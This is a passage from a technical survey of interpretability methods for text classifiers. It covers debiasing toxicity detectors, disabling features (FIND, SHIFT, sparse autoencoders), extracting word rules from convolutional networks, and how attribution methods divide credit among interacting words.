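They repaired the data without changing the network's design. They added 4,620 harmless texts containing the worst-affected terms, taken from Wikipedia articles, which was enough to lower the toxic share for each term to the average. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the networks were sensitive to length. As a control, they added 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles to another copy of the data. They then trained ten networks on each version.

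To test the networks, they put identity terms into templates such as "I am [identity]", which is harmless, and "I hate all [identity]", which is toxic. This gave 77,000 examples. They measured how unevenly a network treats the terms with the false positive equality difference:

FPED = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the network flags, and FPR_t is the same rate for texts containing term t. A matching measure, FNED, uses the false negative rate, the share of toxic texts that the network misses. Both measures are 0 if the network makes each kind of error at the same rate for every term.

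| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| With random texts | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| With balancing texts | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 | 30.73 |

The test covered about 50 terms, so a single network's FPED could not exceed 50, and these sums presumably cover all ten runs. If so, the average gap in false positive rate per term fell from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11. The repair removed less than a third of the gap but barely reduced performance on ordinary comments. Adding random texts did not help, so the benefit came from the balance of the added data rather than the amount.

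Whether the remaining bias harms anyone depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that automatically removing high-scoring comments would make it harder to discuss topics where people naturally write "gay". But if moderators review comments before publication, starting with the highest-scoring ones, harmless comments containing "gay" might appear sooner than others.

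### Asking people which features to disable

Dixon and colleagues chose their identity terms by hand, so their method can miss a word nobody thinks to list. Inspecting the learned features might reveal such words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) note in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* that debugging a learned model is hard because the fault usually involves the training data and the learning process. One approach is *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), which lets people inspect a network's features and disable the bad ones.

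They used one-layer networks with 30 filters, ten each of widths 2, 3 and 4. For each filter, they made a word cloud of the n-grams that activated it in the training texts. They found these n-grams with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a feature's value back to the words in proportion to their contributions. In a one-layer network, each word in the highest-scoring n-gram gets its slot score plus an equal share of the bias.

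Ten crowd workers then judged which class each cloud fitted. In the debugging experiments, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues kept a feature only if most workers chose the class that its output weights favoured. They disabled each of the other features by multiplying its output weights by 0, then retrained the output layer on the original data, leaving the filters unchanged.

A preliminary experiment tested whether the workers could recognise useful features. Some networks learned to classify Yelp reviews by sentiment from 500 examples, and others learned to classify Amazon texts by product category from 100. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ranked each network's features by the workers' scores and split them into a top third (A), a middle third (B) and a bottom third (C). The table shows how many points of macro F1, the F-score averaged over classes, the networks lost with each group disabled.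 The sums in brackets give the loss expected if the groups' separate effects added up.

| Groups disabled | Loss on Yelp | Loss on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| B | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| C | −1.1 | 0.8 |
| A and B | 13.3 (7.8) | 27.3 (12.9) |
| A and C | 5.4 (4.5) | 16.0 (9.3) |
| B and C | 2.7 (1.1) | 7.5 (5.2) |

The workers' ranking was informative, since disabling A hurt performance most and disabling C hurt it least. On Yelp, disabling C helped slightly, but by much less than the variation between the three training runs. The workers also noticed some odd uses of features. One feature's word cloud seemed to fit positive reviews, but its output weights were 0.209 for positive and 0.385 for negative.

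In all six comparisons, disabling two groups together lowered the F-score by more than the sum of the drops from disabling each alone. Overlap between the groups would produce this pattern, because each could partly replace the other until both were disabled. But the F-score can also show this pattern without any overlap. If two unrelated features are each enough to classify a review as positive, removing either one leaves the classification unchanged, but removing both may reverse it. Logits would be a better measure here, as they are for interactions between words.

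On the Yelp task, disabling groups A and B together lowered the score of recurrent networks with 30 features by only 3.6 points, compared with 13.3 for the convolutional networks. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues take this as a sign of considerable redundancy. They are less confident about what the recurrent features detect, because disabling group B hurt performance more than disabling the supposedly better group A.

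### Gender in biographies and in abuse

The main experiment tested whether disabling features could reduce gender bias. One set of networks classified biographies as describing surgeons or nurses. Because most of the surgeons were men and most of the nurses were women, such networks often misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. Another set learned to detect abuse from 10,144 tweets in the Waseem dataset, with racist and sexist tweets combined into one "abusive" class. Networks trained on these tweets tend to flag harmless texts about women.

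Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues told the workers not to treat gender words as evidence for either class. They then tried a stricter policy, in which one annotator disabled every feature whose main n-grams contained gender words, even if those n-grams also contained useful evidence. FPED and FNED here compare only texts with male terms and texts with female terms.

| Task and policy | Features disabled, of 30 | Macro F1 | FPED | FNED |
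|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 95.0 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Biographies, crowd workers | 11.3 | 93.4 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Biographies, strict policy | 12 | 93.3 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abuse, original | 0 | 78.3 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abuse, crowd workers | 12 | 77.0 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Abuse, strict policy | 18 | 74.3 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

The method worked well on biographies, where the strict policy cut FPED by about half and FNED by three quarters and lowered macro F1 by less than two points. On abusive tweets, the workers' choices made the bias worse. The strict policy reduced the bias only modestly, while disabling 18 of the 30 features and lowering macro F1 by four points.

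The likely reason bias increased is that many of the abuse features responded to gender and abuse together. For example, one n-gram was "these girls are terrible". The workers reasonably chose "abusive" for word clouds containing such n-grams, so the features stayed. Retraining without the disabled features may then have given these mixed features more weight. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, citing Jacovi and colleagues, acknowledge that if a feature detects both a useful pattern and a harmful one, disabling it removes both.

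They also tested the tweet-trained networks on Wikitoxic, a set of 18,965 Wikipedia comments. The workers' choices increased the gender bias there too. The strict policy reduced FNED but left FPED nearly unchanged, and macro F1 fell by about one point.

The original FPED on Wikitoxic was only 0.052, but this is weak evidence about bias, because a network that flags few comments of any kind can have a small FPED without treating the two groups fairly. The F-score for the abusive class was just 0.179, compared with 0.682 on the tweets. On Wikitoxic, the network made about nine errors, counting both missed abuse and false flags, for every abusive comment it correctly flagged. The lower F-score is good evidence that features learned from this set of tweets do not transfer well.

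### Features that work only on the training data

FIND was more successful at removing features that depended on quirks of the training data. In one experiment, networks learned to distinguish Christian from atheist posts in 20 Newsgroups, an old collection of online discussions. Many of the words they associated with atheism were names such as "Keith" and "Schneider", presumably of frequent participants. Such names would be useless for classifying the web pages that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used as a second test.

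On average, 14.3 of the 30 features were disabled based on the workers' answers. Macro F1 fell from 85.3 to 82.8 on the original newsgroups but rose from 73.1 to 79.9 on the web pages. On the original test set alone, disabling the features would have looked like a mistake.

The gains were much smaller for sentiment networks trained on clothing reviews, because most of their features were already relevant to sentiment. One of the six disabled features responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in praise for children's clothes. Disabling all six lowered macro F1 from 86.2 to 85.6 on clothing, but raised it from 69.5 to 70.1 on music and from 79.3 to 79.7 on mixed products.

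### When another feature fills the gap

Disabling feature j without retraining the output layer subtracts w_j p_j, the feature's contribution in the existing network, from the logit. Retraining the layer afterwards lets the other features compensate, so the final result measures how well the network can perform without feature j.

Suppose features G and H both respond to texts about women, always have the same value, and have output weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Together they contribute 1.4 times that value to the output. Disabling G reduces this to 0.6 times, but retraining on the same biased data can raise H's weight to 1.4, which restores the original bias in full.

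Partial overlap allows partial recovery. If G and H have a correlation of 0.6, a least-squares fit that originally gave them these weights would raise H's weight by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, to 1.08. (A classifier trained on probabilities would follow this only roughly.)

The biography results fit this account. Networks lost less than two points of macro F1 after 12 of their 30 features were disabled, so the other features must have carried most of the useful information. Some gender bias also remained, perhaps because phrases about nursing still carried information about gender. But Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report only one set of scores for each edited network, so the effects of disabling and retraining are hard to separate. They also did not disable 12 random features for comparison, so the small loss could mean either that the features overlapped or that the disabled ones had never mattered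 much.

### Disabling features in language models

Checking features by hand takes more work in larger networks. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that the standard BERT model has 768 features before its output layer. Later studies often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is meant to have one recognisable meaning, which would help with the mixed features that limited FIND.

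*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, a close relative of FIND, and tested it on the same kind of biographies. The researchers inspected the features that a profession classifier used, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, and disabled them. This removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender, with most of the improvement coming before any retraining. Choosing the features by inspection worked as well as using gender labels to find and disable the 55 features with the most effect on gender predictions.

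*Sparse Feature Circuits* compares disabling features with and without retraining, which the FIND results do not, and finds that retraining is not essential. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also makes this comparison on biographies, using a method that needs fewer features and less computing time than SHIFT.

Disabling features is also a practical way to test whether they are distinct in meaning. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates SHIFT and scores the autoencoder by the classifier's accuracy afterwards. If gender and profession have separate features, the classifier should still recognise professions after the gender features are removed. If the features mix the two, as the phrase "she supervises nursing students" does, removing gender will also remove evidence of profession. The test covers only the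 properties that someone has chosen to separate.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses sparse features directly as toxicity detectors. It selects features that are active much more often on toxic texts than on clean ones, then applies them as rules to new texts. Anyone can trace a flag to a feature, a layer and a position in the text. But the selection relies on the same kind of frequency difference that caused errors in Jigsaw's early networks. If the toxic examples mention gay people unusually often, a feature for "gay" could be selected. The method is simple because nobody needs to interpret the features before using them, but that also makes such a mistake easier to miss.

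*UNMASK* (2026) looked for misleading features in BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on CivilComments, a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity. It found ten features that, when removed together, affected both models in all three training runs. Six contained words for demographic groups, such as religious or racial ones, and a seventh concerned gender without containing such a word, so the problem that Dixon and colleagues described in 2017 also affects transformers. Another feature responded to interjections. Removing its cue alone did not shift BERT's predictions, but the feature contributed in combination with the others, so a developer who tested features one at a time would probably have left it in place.

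## Can the network be rewritten as explicit word rules?

Disabling faulty features leaves the rest of the network as hard to understand as before. If word rules could replace the whole network, a moderator could read each rule and correct the bad ones. A single rule can replace the toy network from the first section: a text is abusive if it contains "you idiot" or "you fool".

Feature A is 2 if "you" comes directly before "idiot" or "fool" and 0 otherwise. Feature B is 2 if the text contains either insult and 0 otherwise. The logit, 2A + B − 2.5, is at least 1.5 when A is 2 and at most −0.5 when A is 0, so the label depends only on A. The rule therefore matches the network's label on every possible text, which is a fidelity of 100%.

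Filter B never changes the label, but it changes the probability, which is 38% for "an idiot" and 8% for "nice day". If a website sent every text above 30% to a moderator, the equivalent rule would be "contains 'idiot' or 'fool'", and filter A would make no difference. A rule that matches the network exactly at one cut-off can therefore fail at another.

The translation is easy here because only three words matter and each feature has only two possible values. In a trained network, every word has a score in every slot. The 18,765 different words in Kim's film-review data can form about 6.6 trillion 3-grams, so a complete list of their scores would be exact but too long to be useful. The practical problem is how closely a much shorter set of rules can match the original network.

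### Reading rules from the weights

Libovický tried this on film reviews from IMDB, half of them positive, with 17,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The networks followed Kim's design. Their maximum filter width varied from 1 to 5, and each network had 500 filters of each width from 1 up to its maximum.

For each slot of each filter, Libovický listed the words with the highest slot scores. One filter of width 1 gave "perfect", "brilliant" and "innocent". A filter of width 3 with a negative output weight gave these words:

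| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| yawn | disappointing | heather |
| incoherent | acquit | boredom |
| ludicrous | appalled | pasolini |

A filter of width 1 becomes the rule "the text contains one of these words". Libovický interpreted wider filters in two ways. Under the "and" reading, the text must contain an n-gram with a listed word in every slot, so the table above represents 27 possible 3-grams. Under the "or" reading, any one listed word is enough. Max-pooling becomes "there exists", so a match counts anywhere in the review.

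To classify a review, Libovický compared the matches from filters with positive and negative output weights, and chose the class that prevailed. This ignores both how high an n-gram scored and how large the output weights were. In a second experiment, Libovický trained a new linear classifier on the yes-or-no results of the rules. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Maximum width | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
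|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 83.4 | 85.9 | 87.2 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| "And" rules | 83.0 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| "Or" rules | 83.0 | 81.5 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| New classifier | 86.2 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 86.1 | 85.9 |

With single-word filters, the rules are almost as accurate as the network. Adding wider filters raises the network's accuracy by 4.4 points but slightly lowers the rules' accuracy. This supports Libovický's view that neither reading of the wide filters is entirely correct. Libovický also concludes that the filters of width 1 are the most important, but this is less certain. The "and" rules for wide filters may almost never match, because they require phrases that hardly anyone writes, such as "yawn disappointing heather". The vote would then depend on the single-word filters, even if the wide ones matter a lot in the network.

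Listing only the highest-scoring words also hides any slot whose main effect is to lower the score when a particular word appears. Libovický found fewer function words in the lists from networks with wider filters, and took this as a sign that wide filters probably do not capture complex phrases. But a filter that gives "not" a strongly negative slot score would never have "not" on its list, even though it responds to negation.

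The extracted words are mostly sensible. About 60% appear in a published lexicon of positive and negative opinion words, and the signs of the output weights agree with the lexicon more than 99% of the time. Proper nouns make up 1.1% of the extracted words at width 1 and 8.5% at a maximum width of 5. Names such as "pasolini" may help with this collection of reviews but would be poor general rules for sentiment.

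### Accuracy is not fidelity

Libovický says the rules "fully reconstruct" the network. His main support is the new linear classifier, which is a different model. It uses words taken from the old filters, but its weights were newly trained, apparently on the reviews' true labels. At width 1, it is 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the network, so the two must disagree on at least 700 of the 25,000 test reviews.

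*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on rule extraction, a field that began in 1988. It lists accuracy and fidelity as separate measures of quality. Accuracy compares the rules' predictions with the true labels, and fidelity compares them with the network's predictions.

With two categories, the two models disagree on a text exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and these add up to no more than 1, then

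1 − (e₁ + e₂) ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |e₁ − e₂|

At width 1, the network's error rate is 16.6% and the rules' is 17.0%. Their fidelity could therefore be anywhere from 66.4%, if the two are never wrong on the same text, to 99.6%, if the rules are wrong on every text the network gets wrong. If the errors were statistically independent, fidelity would be about 72%.

Libovický does not report the true figure, but it is probably near the top of this range, because the rules come from the network's own weights and some reviews are hard for any classifier. At a maximum width of 5, the "and" rules cannot have a fidelity above 94.2%, because their accuracy is 5.8 points below the network's.

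The distinction matters most when the network is wrong. If a classifier removes someone's harmless post, that person wants to know what triggered the removal. A rule that correctly labels the post harmless doesn't explain this, because it doesn't reproduce the mistake. Rules that correct the network's mistakes make a better classifier but a less accurate explanation of the existing one.

### Filters as soft patterns

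An exact translation is possible if the rules can have scores. *SoPa* (Schwartz, Thomson and Smith, 2018) shows that a one-layer convolutional network with max-pooling is equivalent to a set of weighted finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton reads a text word by word and moves between a fixed number of states. In a weighted automaton, each move also has a score, and the scores along a path measure how well the text matches.

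A filter of width n becomes a chain of n + 1 states. Each move from one state to the next reads one word and adds that word's score for the slot. For filter A, the first move adds 2 for "you" and the second adds 3 for "idiot" or "fool". All other words add 0. The bias of −3 can be added on either move. Starting the chain at every position in the text and keeping the highest total gives the same result as max-pooling.

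This is a restricted automaton because it can match only runs of exactly n words. Schwartz and colleagues' classifier, SoPa, also lets an automaton stay in the same state while it reads an extra word, or move forward without reading one. With the first option, the pattern for filter A could match "you are an idiot", which the toy network misses.

The added flexibility made little difference to accuracy in their tests. With other settings matched, accuracy on film-review sentences was 84.8% with both options and 85.0% with neither. On Amazon electronics reviews, it was 90.0% with both and 89.5% with neither.

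Each filter is exactly a soft pattern, which gives every n-gram a score, whereas a word rule gives a yes or a no. If the automaton's moves can only be allowed or forbidden, adding scores becomes "and", and taking the highest score becomes "or". Schwartz and colleagues note that these simpler automata recognise regular languages, the sets of texts that ordinary search patterns can describe.

When each word's score is reduced to yes or no, a strong word can no longer make up for a weak one. In the electronics filter from Jacovi and colleagues, "isolation proves invaluable" scores 5.61, mostly from its last word, and "still holding strong" scores 5.37. Suppose the filter's threshold is 5, so both pass. A yes-or-no chain that accepts both must allow "isolation" in slot 1, "holding" in slot 2 and "strong" in slot 3. It therefore also accepts "isolation holding strong", which scores only 0.39 +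 1.81 + 1.98 = 4.18. Listing whole n-grams instead of allowed words would avoid this error, but the list would soon become very long.

The same thing happens when the classifier combines several features. Suppose feature G is 3 for "idiot" and 1 for "silly", feature H is 2 for "dear", and the logit is G − H. The classifier labels "dear idiot" abusive because its logit is 1, but not "silly dear", whose logit is −1. If we record only whether each feature is above zero, the two texts have the same record, so no rule based on those records can reproduce both labels. A second threshold for G, at 2, would distinguish the texts but add another condition to the rule.

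Schwartz and colleagues also trained a classifier on hard patterns, which consist of one to six specific words with optional gaps between them. This gives some idea of how much soft matching helps accuracy:

| Classifier | Film-review sentences | Electronics reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Hard patterns | 75.5% | 88.5% |
| Convolutional network | 82.2% | 90.2% |
| SoPa | 85.6% | 90.5% |

The hard patterns did much worse on the film sentences, with 6,920 training examples, than on the electronics reviews, with 20,000. This would be expected if they have to learn about each word separately. A soft pattern can apply what it learns about "engrossing" to "mesmerizing", because the words have similar vectors. The comparison does not measure fidelity, because the hard patterns came from the training texts and not from the network.

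### Putting several thresholds on each feature

In *A Rule Extraction Study Based on a Convolutional Neural Network*, Bologna (2018) turned a trained network into rules by using many thresholds per feature. The method keeps the filters and max-pooling but replaces the output layer with a DIMLP, a "discretized interpretable multilayer perceptron". The DIMLP rounds each pooled feature to one of a fixed number of levels before applying the original output weights. With enough levels, it gives nearly the same results as the original layer.

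Since a rounded feature changes only at known values, an algorithm can find ranges of feature values within which the label stays the same. It then writes each set of ranges as a rule. In a network with 50 filters of width 1 and 50 of width 2, trained on film-review sentences, this rule covered the most training examples:

f₅₁ < 0.285 and f₆₅ < 0.09 and f₇₀ < 0.275 and f₇₄ ≥ 0.185 and f₈₇ < 0.305 and f₉₉ < 0.06 → positive

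Each f is the pooled value of a filter, and all six filters here have width 2. To translate the rule into words, Bologna listed the 2-grams in the data that reach each threshold. The condition on f₇₄ requires at least one of 1,218 2-grams to be present. The other five conditions require 12,730 2-grams to be absent, so the rule can be written in words but is far too long to read.

A single match is much easier to understand, because one can look up which 2-gram in the sentence produced the value of f₇₄. This also helps explain errors. The rule wrongly labelled as positive a sentence that described a film as "not very compelling or much fun". Bologna attributes this to the rule ignoring the "not" before "very compelling". A filter of width 2 cannot cover all three words.

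Bologna (2019), in *A Simple Convolutional Neural Network with Rule Extraction*, tested the method on a network with 40 filters of each width from 1 to 3. For comparison, Bologna also trained decision trees to reproduce the network's answers without using its filters. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call methods of this second kind pedagogical, because they treat the network as a black box that supplies the answers. The ranges below cover different settings:

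| | Test accuracy | Fidelity | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 74.1% | | |
| DIMLP rules | 73.6–73.7% | 95.3–95.8% | 566–652 |
| Decision trees | 57.5–59.7% | 60.9–62.7% | 144–798 |

Access to the filters made a large difference. The biggest trees matched the network's predictions on every training sentence but on only 60.9% of the test sentences, so they had mostly memorised its predictions. Fidelity, like accuracy, therefore needs to be tested on unseen texts.

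The DIMLP rules match the network on about 19 sentences in 20, which is good evidence that rules can follow the output layer closely. But even the smallest rule set contains about 5,000 conditions, while the output layer it replaces has only 240 weights (120 features times two classes), and the rules still have to be translated into words. They are more useful for finding the few conditions that applied to a particular text than for describing the whole layer. The Anchors method searches directly for a short rule around a single prediction.

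### Shorter rules with more errors

An M-of-N rule requires at least M of N conditions to hold. For example, "at least two of these three: contains 'idiot', contains 'fool', does not contain 'thanks'" is a 2-of-3 rule. Such a rule resembles a weighted sum with equal weights, so it can be much shorter than a list of separate cases.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, looked for such rules one layer at a time. To explain a unit, their algorithm turns each of its inputs into a yes-or-no condition and sorts the conditions by the size of the input's weight. For every N, it takes the N conditions with the largest weights and tries every M. It then chooses the rule R with the lowest value of

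L(R) = E(R) + β · C(R)

E is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree, C measures the rule's complexity, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. C is based on the number of conditions needed to write out the rule using only "and" and "or", converted to a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. For example, a 3-of-4 rule has four combinations of three conditions, or 12 conditions in total.

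For one unit in an image classifier, raising β gave these rules:

| Rule | Conditions when written out | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 6,435 | 2.5% |
| 3-of-4 | 12 | 4.3% |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 13% |

The paper gives the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%. These are almost certainly proportions with a percent sign added by mistake, because another error, given as 0.013%, matches an accuracy of 98.7% in the results table (an error of 1.3%, or 0.013).

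The middle rule is the obvious choice because it is vastly simpler than the first and only slightly less faithful. For most inner layers, rules could not be simplified this much without losing more fidelity. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because many inputs that hardly matter individually have a large effect together. Output layers were much easier to describe with rules. In three image classifiers, rules with a small complexity penalty agreed with the output units 98.7% to 99.9% of the time.

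That is encouraging for a one-layer text network, whose output layer takes the pooled features directly as input. But Odense and d'Avila Garcez did not test on text, and they gave each layer its true inputs from the network. A complete set of word rules would first have to predict the features from the words, and any errors in those predictions would carry over into the output rules.

Libovický's vote is also an M-of-N rule. Suppose 250 of 500 single-word filters have positive output weights and the other 250 have negative ones. A review is positive if more positive rules than negative ones match. This is the same as requiring at least 251 of 500 conditions, where each condition is that a positive rule matches or that a negative rule does not. Written out with "and" and "or", the rule would have about 10¹⁴⁹ cases, yet a majority vote is easy to understand. The complexity formula is a poor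 guide to how hard some rules are for people to follow. This vote is hard to check because of the 500 word lists behind it.

### When a word has no fixed score

All these translations into words depend on each word having one fixed vector, and therefore one fixed score in each slot of a filter. This does not hold if the filters take contextual vectors from a transformer such as BERT as input.

Suppose a filter gives "idiot" a slot score of 3 in "you idiot" but only 1 in "he shouted 'you idiot' at me". The same 2-gram could then score above the filter's threshold in one text and below it in the other. The rule "contains 'you idiot'" would match both texts, and a longer list of 2-grams would not help. The rule would need conditions on words outside the filter's window, potentially anywhere in the text.

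*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes two sources of the problem. Attention layers move information between words, so the vector for "plays" can contain information about "Jordan" from elsewhere in the sentence. Other layers then process this mixture, often with units that each respond to several unrelated things.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) shows where simple rules still apply. At the input, before any mixing, each vector belongs to one token (a word or part of a word), so rules can refer directly to tokens. One such rule is that "Vancouver" followed somewhere later by "speaks" promotes "English". Later attention layers need rules built on those of earlier layers. Most transformers also contain non-linear layers between the attention layers, so a description that omits them is incomplete.

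Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, extracted rules from a transformer by starting with its internal units instead of words. They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with 66 million parameters, to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each unit and emotion, they chose the threshold that best separated tweets with that emotion from the rest. They kept the 15 best units for each emotion, recorded which combinations of them were active in the tweets, and used a decision tree to shorten the resulting rules.

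Rules based on the sixth (final) layer were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the model. There were 114 combinations of conditions, averaging four to six conditions each. Rules from the first layer were only 38.92% accurate, so the information that makes short rules possible appears mainly towards the end of the network.

The nearly identical accuracies again don't establish fidelity, which is how often the two versions give the same answer. Each version is wrong on about 19.4% of tweets, so they could disagree on as many as 39% if their errors fell on different tweets. Geng and colleagues report fidelity only for small benchmarks without text, where it was between 90% and 93%.

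To connect the rules to words, they masked one word at a time and checked whether an active rule stopped applying. For sadness, the last layer gave sensible words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression", each with a rough position in the sentence. The resulting word rules had an F-score of only 0.499 for sadness, though a standard emotion dictionary scored 0.297. Accuracy over four emotions and an F-score for one are not directly comparable, but the drop suggests that translating the rules into words loses a great deal. The model may therefore not follow word rules, even though rules easily describe its last layer.

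A more direct test would be to put a convolutional network on top of BERT, collect the slot scores of "idiot" in thousands of texts, and measure how much they vary. A word list would still be a fair approximation if the scores varied little compared with the differences between words, but no word list could be faithful if they often crossed the filter's threshold.

### Rules that people write for offensive text

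Developers can also write the rules themselves and use them as the classifier. Fidelity is then not a problem, because the rule that matched is the actual reason for the flag. The remaining questions are how many flags are correct and how much of the offensive text the rules find.

Gémes, Kovács and Recski's 2022 paper *Offensive Text Detection Across Languages and Datasets Using Rule-based and Hybrid Methods* compared such rules with BERT models on English and German social media posts. Their software turned each post into a graph of its meaning, with concepts as nodes and relations such as "object of" as links. It then suggested small pieces of these graphs that helped separate offensive posts from the rest as rules, which the researchers chose from and edited by hand.

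The rules that found the most offensive posts were single words, mainly insults and profanities. Rules with several parts helped limit false alarms. In one English training set, "shame" appeared in more than 200 offensive posts and 43 that were not offensive. Requiring the object of "shame" to be something like a person, a party or the media reduced the false alarms to 8, but also the correct matches to 103. Another rule matched the German word "normal" only when the writer negated it, even if other words separated it from the negation.

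The table compares the finished rules with a BERT model trained on the same dataset. The figures are percentages for the offensive class:

| Dataset | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | BERT: precision | BERT: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English HASOC 2019 | 73.2 | 35.1 | 59.0 | 75.3 |
| English HASOC 2020 | 95.3 | 74.6 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| English HASOC 2021 | 87.2 | 45.1 | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| German HASOC 2020 | 92.4 | 28.3 | 69.6 | 74.7 |
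| German GermEval 2021 | 65.4 | 9.7 | 67.3 | 19.4 |

Gémes and colleagues say the rules had the highest precision on every dataset, but the last row is an exception. In the other four rows, the rules were more precise than BERT but missed many more offensive posts. They found little more than a quarter of the offensive posts in the German HASOC data.

Gémes and colleagues suggest that moderators might prefer the 2020 English rules to a more accurate neural network, because the rules are transparent and more than 95% of the posts they flag are offensive. That precision would probably not hold on a real platform. The published figures imply that about half of the test posts were offensive and that the rules flagged 3.8% of the inoffensive ones. If 5% of posts were offensive and each method still flagged the same shares of offensive and inoffensive posts, precision would fall to about 51% for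 the rules and 35% for BERT. The drop might be smaller, since the organisers selected the posts with a classifier trained on hate speech, and ordinary harmless posts may be easier to recognise.

Rules can also work alongside a network, so that the system flags a post if either one does. This hardly changed the results of models that already had training data in the language being tested. It helped a multilingual BERT model trained only on English examples, raising its F-score on German HASOC posts from 52.9 to 61.9. Flags from the rules have an exact explanation, but those raised only by the network still need one.

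Some of the remaining errors would be hard to fix with any word rule. All the systems in the error analysis missed a sarcastic German comment that asks whether someone is clairvoyant and contains no offensive word. Annotators also marked some friendly or neutral posts as offensive because of a swear word, but marked similar posts with the same word as harmless. A rule based on that word alone must get one of the two groups wrong.

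## How do attribution methods share credit among words that interact?

Word rules try to cover every text at once. An attribution explains one decision on one text by giving each word a number for its share in it, and websites or researchers usually show these numbers by highlighting the words. The features' contributions to the logit add up exactly in a one-layer network, but the words' effects need not. Four runs of the toy network show why:

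| Text | Logit |
|---|---|
| you idiot | 3.5 |
| (blank) idiot | −0.5 |
| you (blank) | −2.5 |
| (blank) (blank) | −2.5 |

Let y be 1 if "you" is present and 0 if a blank replaces it, and let i do the same for "idiot". All four logits then follow from

logit = −2.5 + 2i + 4yi

The last term applies only when both words are present, so it is an interaction of +4, measured by adding words to a blank text. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they divide those 4 points, but also in how they treat two n-grams that could each supply the same filter's maximum.

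### Replacing one word at a time

Occlusion gives "you" a score of 4 and "idiot" a score of 6. Each score correctly measures how much the classifier's output would change if the writer deleted only that word. But the two words together add only 6 points, so the scores count the shared 4 points twice. Anyone who read them as shares would wrongly conclude that "you" supplied 40% of the evidence for abuse.

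The comment "you idiot, you fool" causes the opposite problem. (The network ignores the comma.) "You idiot" and "you fool" both score 5 on filter A, so if a blank replaces "idiot", max-pooling takes "you fool" and the logit stays at 3.5. Replacing only "fool" also changes nothing. Replacing both insults lowers the logit by 6. With f for "fool" and both "you"s kept,

logit = −2.5 + 6i + 6f − 6if

and the interaction is −6. Occlusion gives each insult 0, and it gives each "you" 0 as well. A moderator who saw four zeros might well think the network had flagged the comment for no reason.

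### Gradients

The gradient measures how fast the logit changes as each number in a word's vector changes slightly. A vector of 300 numbers has 300 such rates, which have to be combined into one score for the word. Gholizadeh and Zhou (2021), in *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, describe adding up the squares of the rates. They point out that this sum is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word counted for or against the decision. Another common method multiplies each rate by the corresponding number in the vector and adds the products.

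For "you idiot", both filters are above zero, and near this text the logit behaves like 4y + 8i − 8.5. Gradient times input therefore gives "you" 4 and "idiot" 8. The total of 12 is twice the real effect, because the gradient measures only the effect of small changes and leaves out the bias that the two words had to offset.

Integrated gradients correct this by starting from a baseline x′, such as a text of blanks, and averaging the gradient along a straight path to the actual text x:

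IG_k = (x_k − x′_k) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_k dα

Both words are scaled up together. At strength α, filter A's score is 5α − 3, which is positive only once α passes 0.6. "You" therefore gets credit over only the last 40% of the path, which gives it 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. "Idiot" gets 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 through filter A and 2 through filter B, for a total of 4.4. The scores now add up to 6. A method is called complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline.

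At a max-pooling layer, each filter's gradient passes only through the n-gram with the highest score. Integrated gradients do not change this if the baseline is a vector of zeros, because scaling all the word vectors by α multiplies every n-gram's score by the same α. The same n-gram therefore has the highest score throughout, and one that scores 0.01 less gets no credit from that filter.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

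Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which FIND used for its word clouds, can also start from the logit. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) describes how LRP keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer, and how max-pooling gives all the relevance to the input with the largest value. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), which applies LRP to a convolutional text classifier, compares this max-pooling rule to the way gradients are passed back during training.

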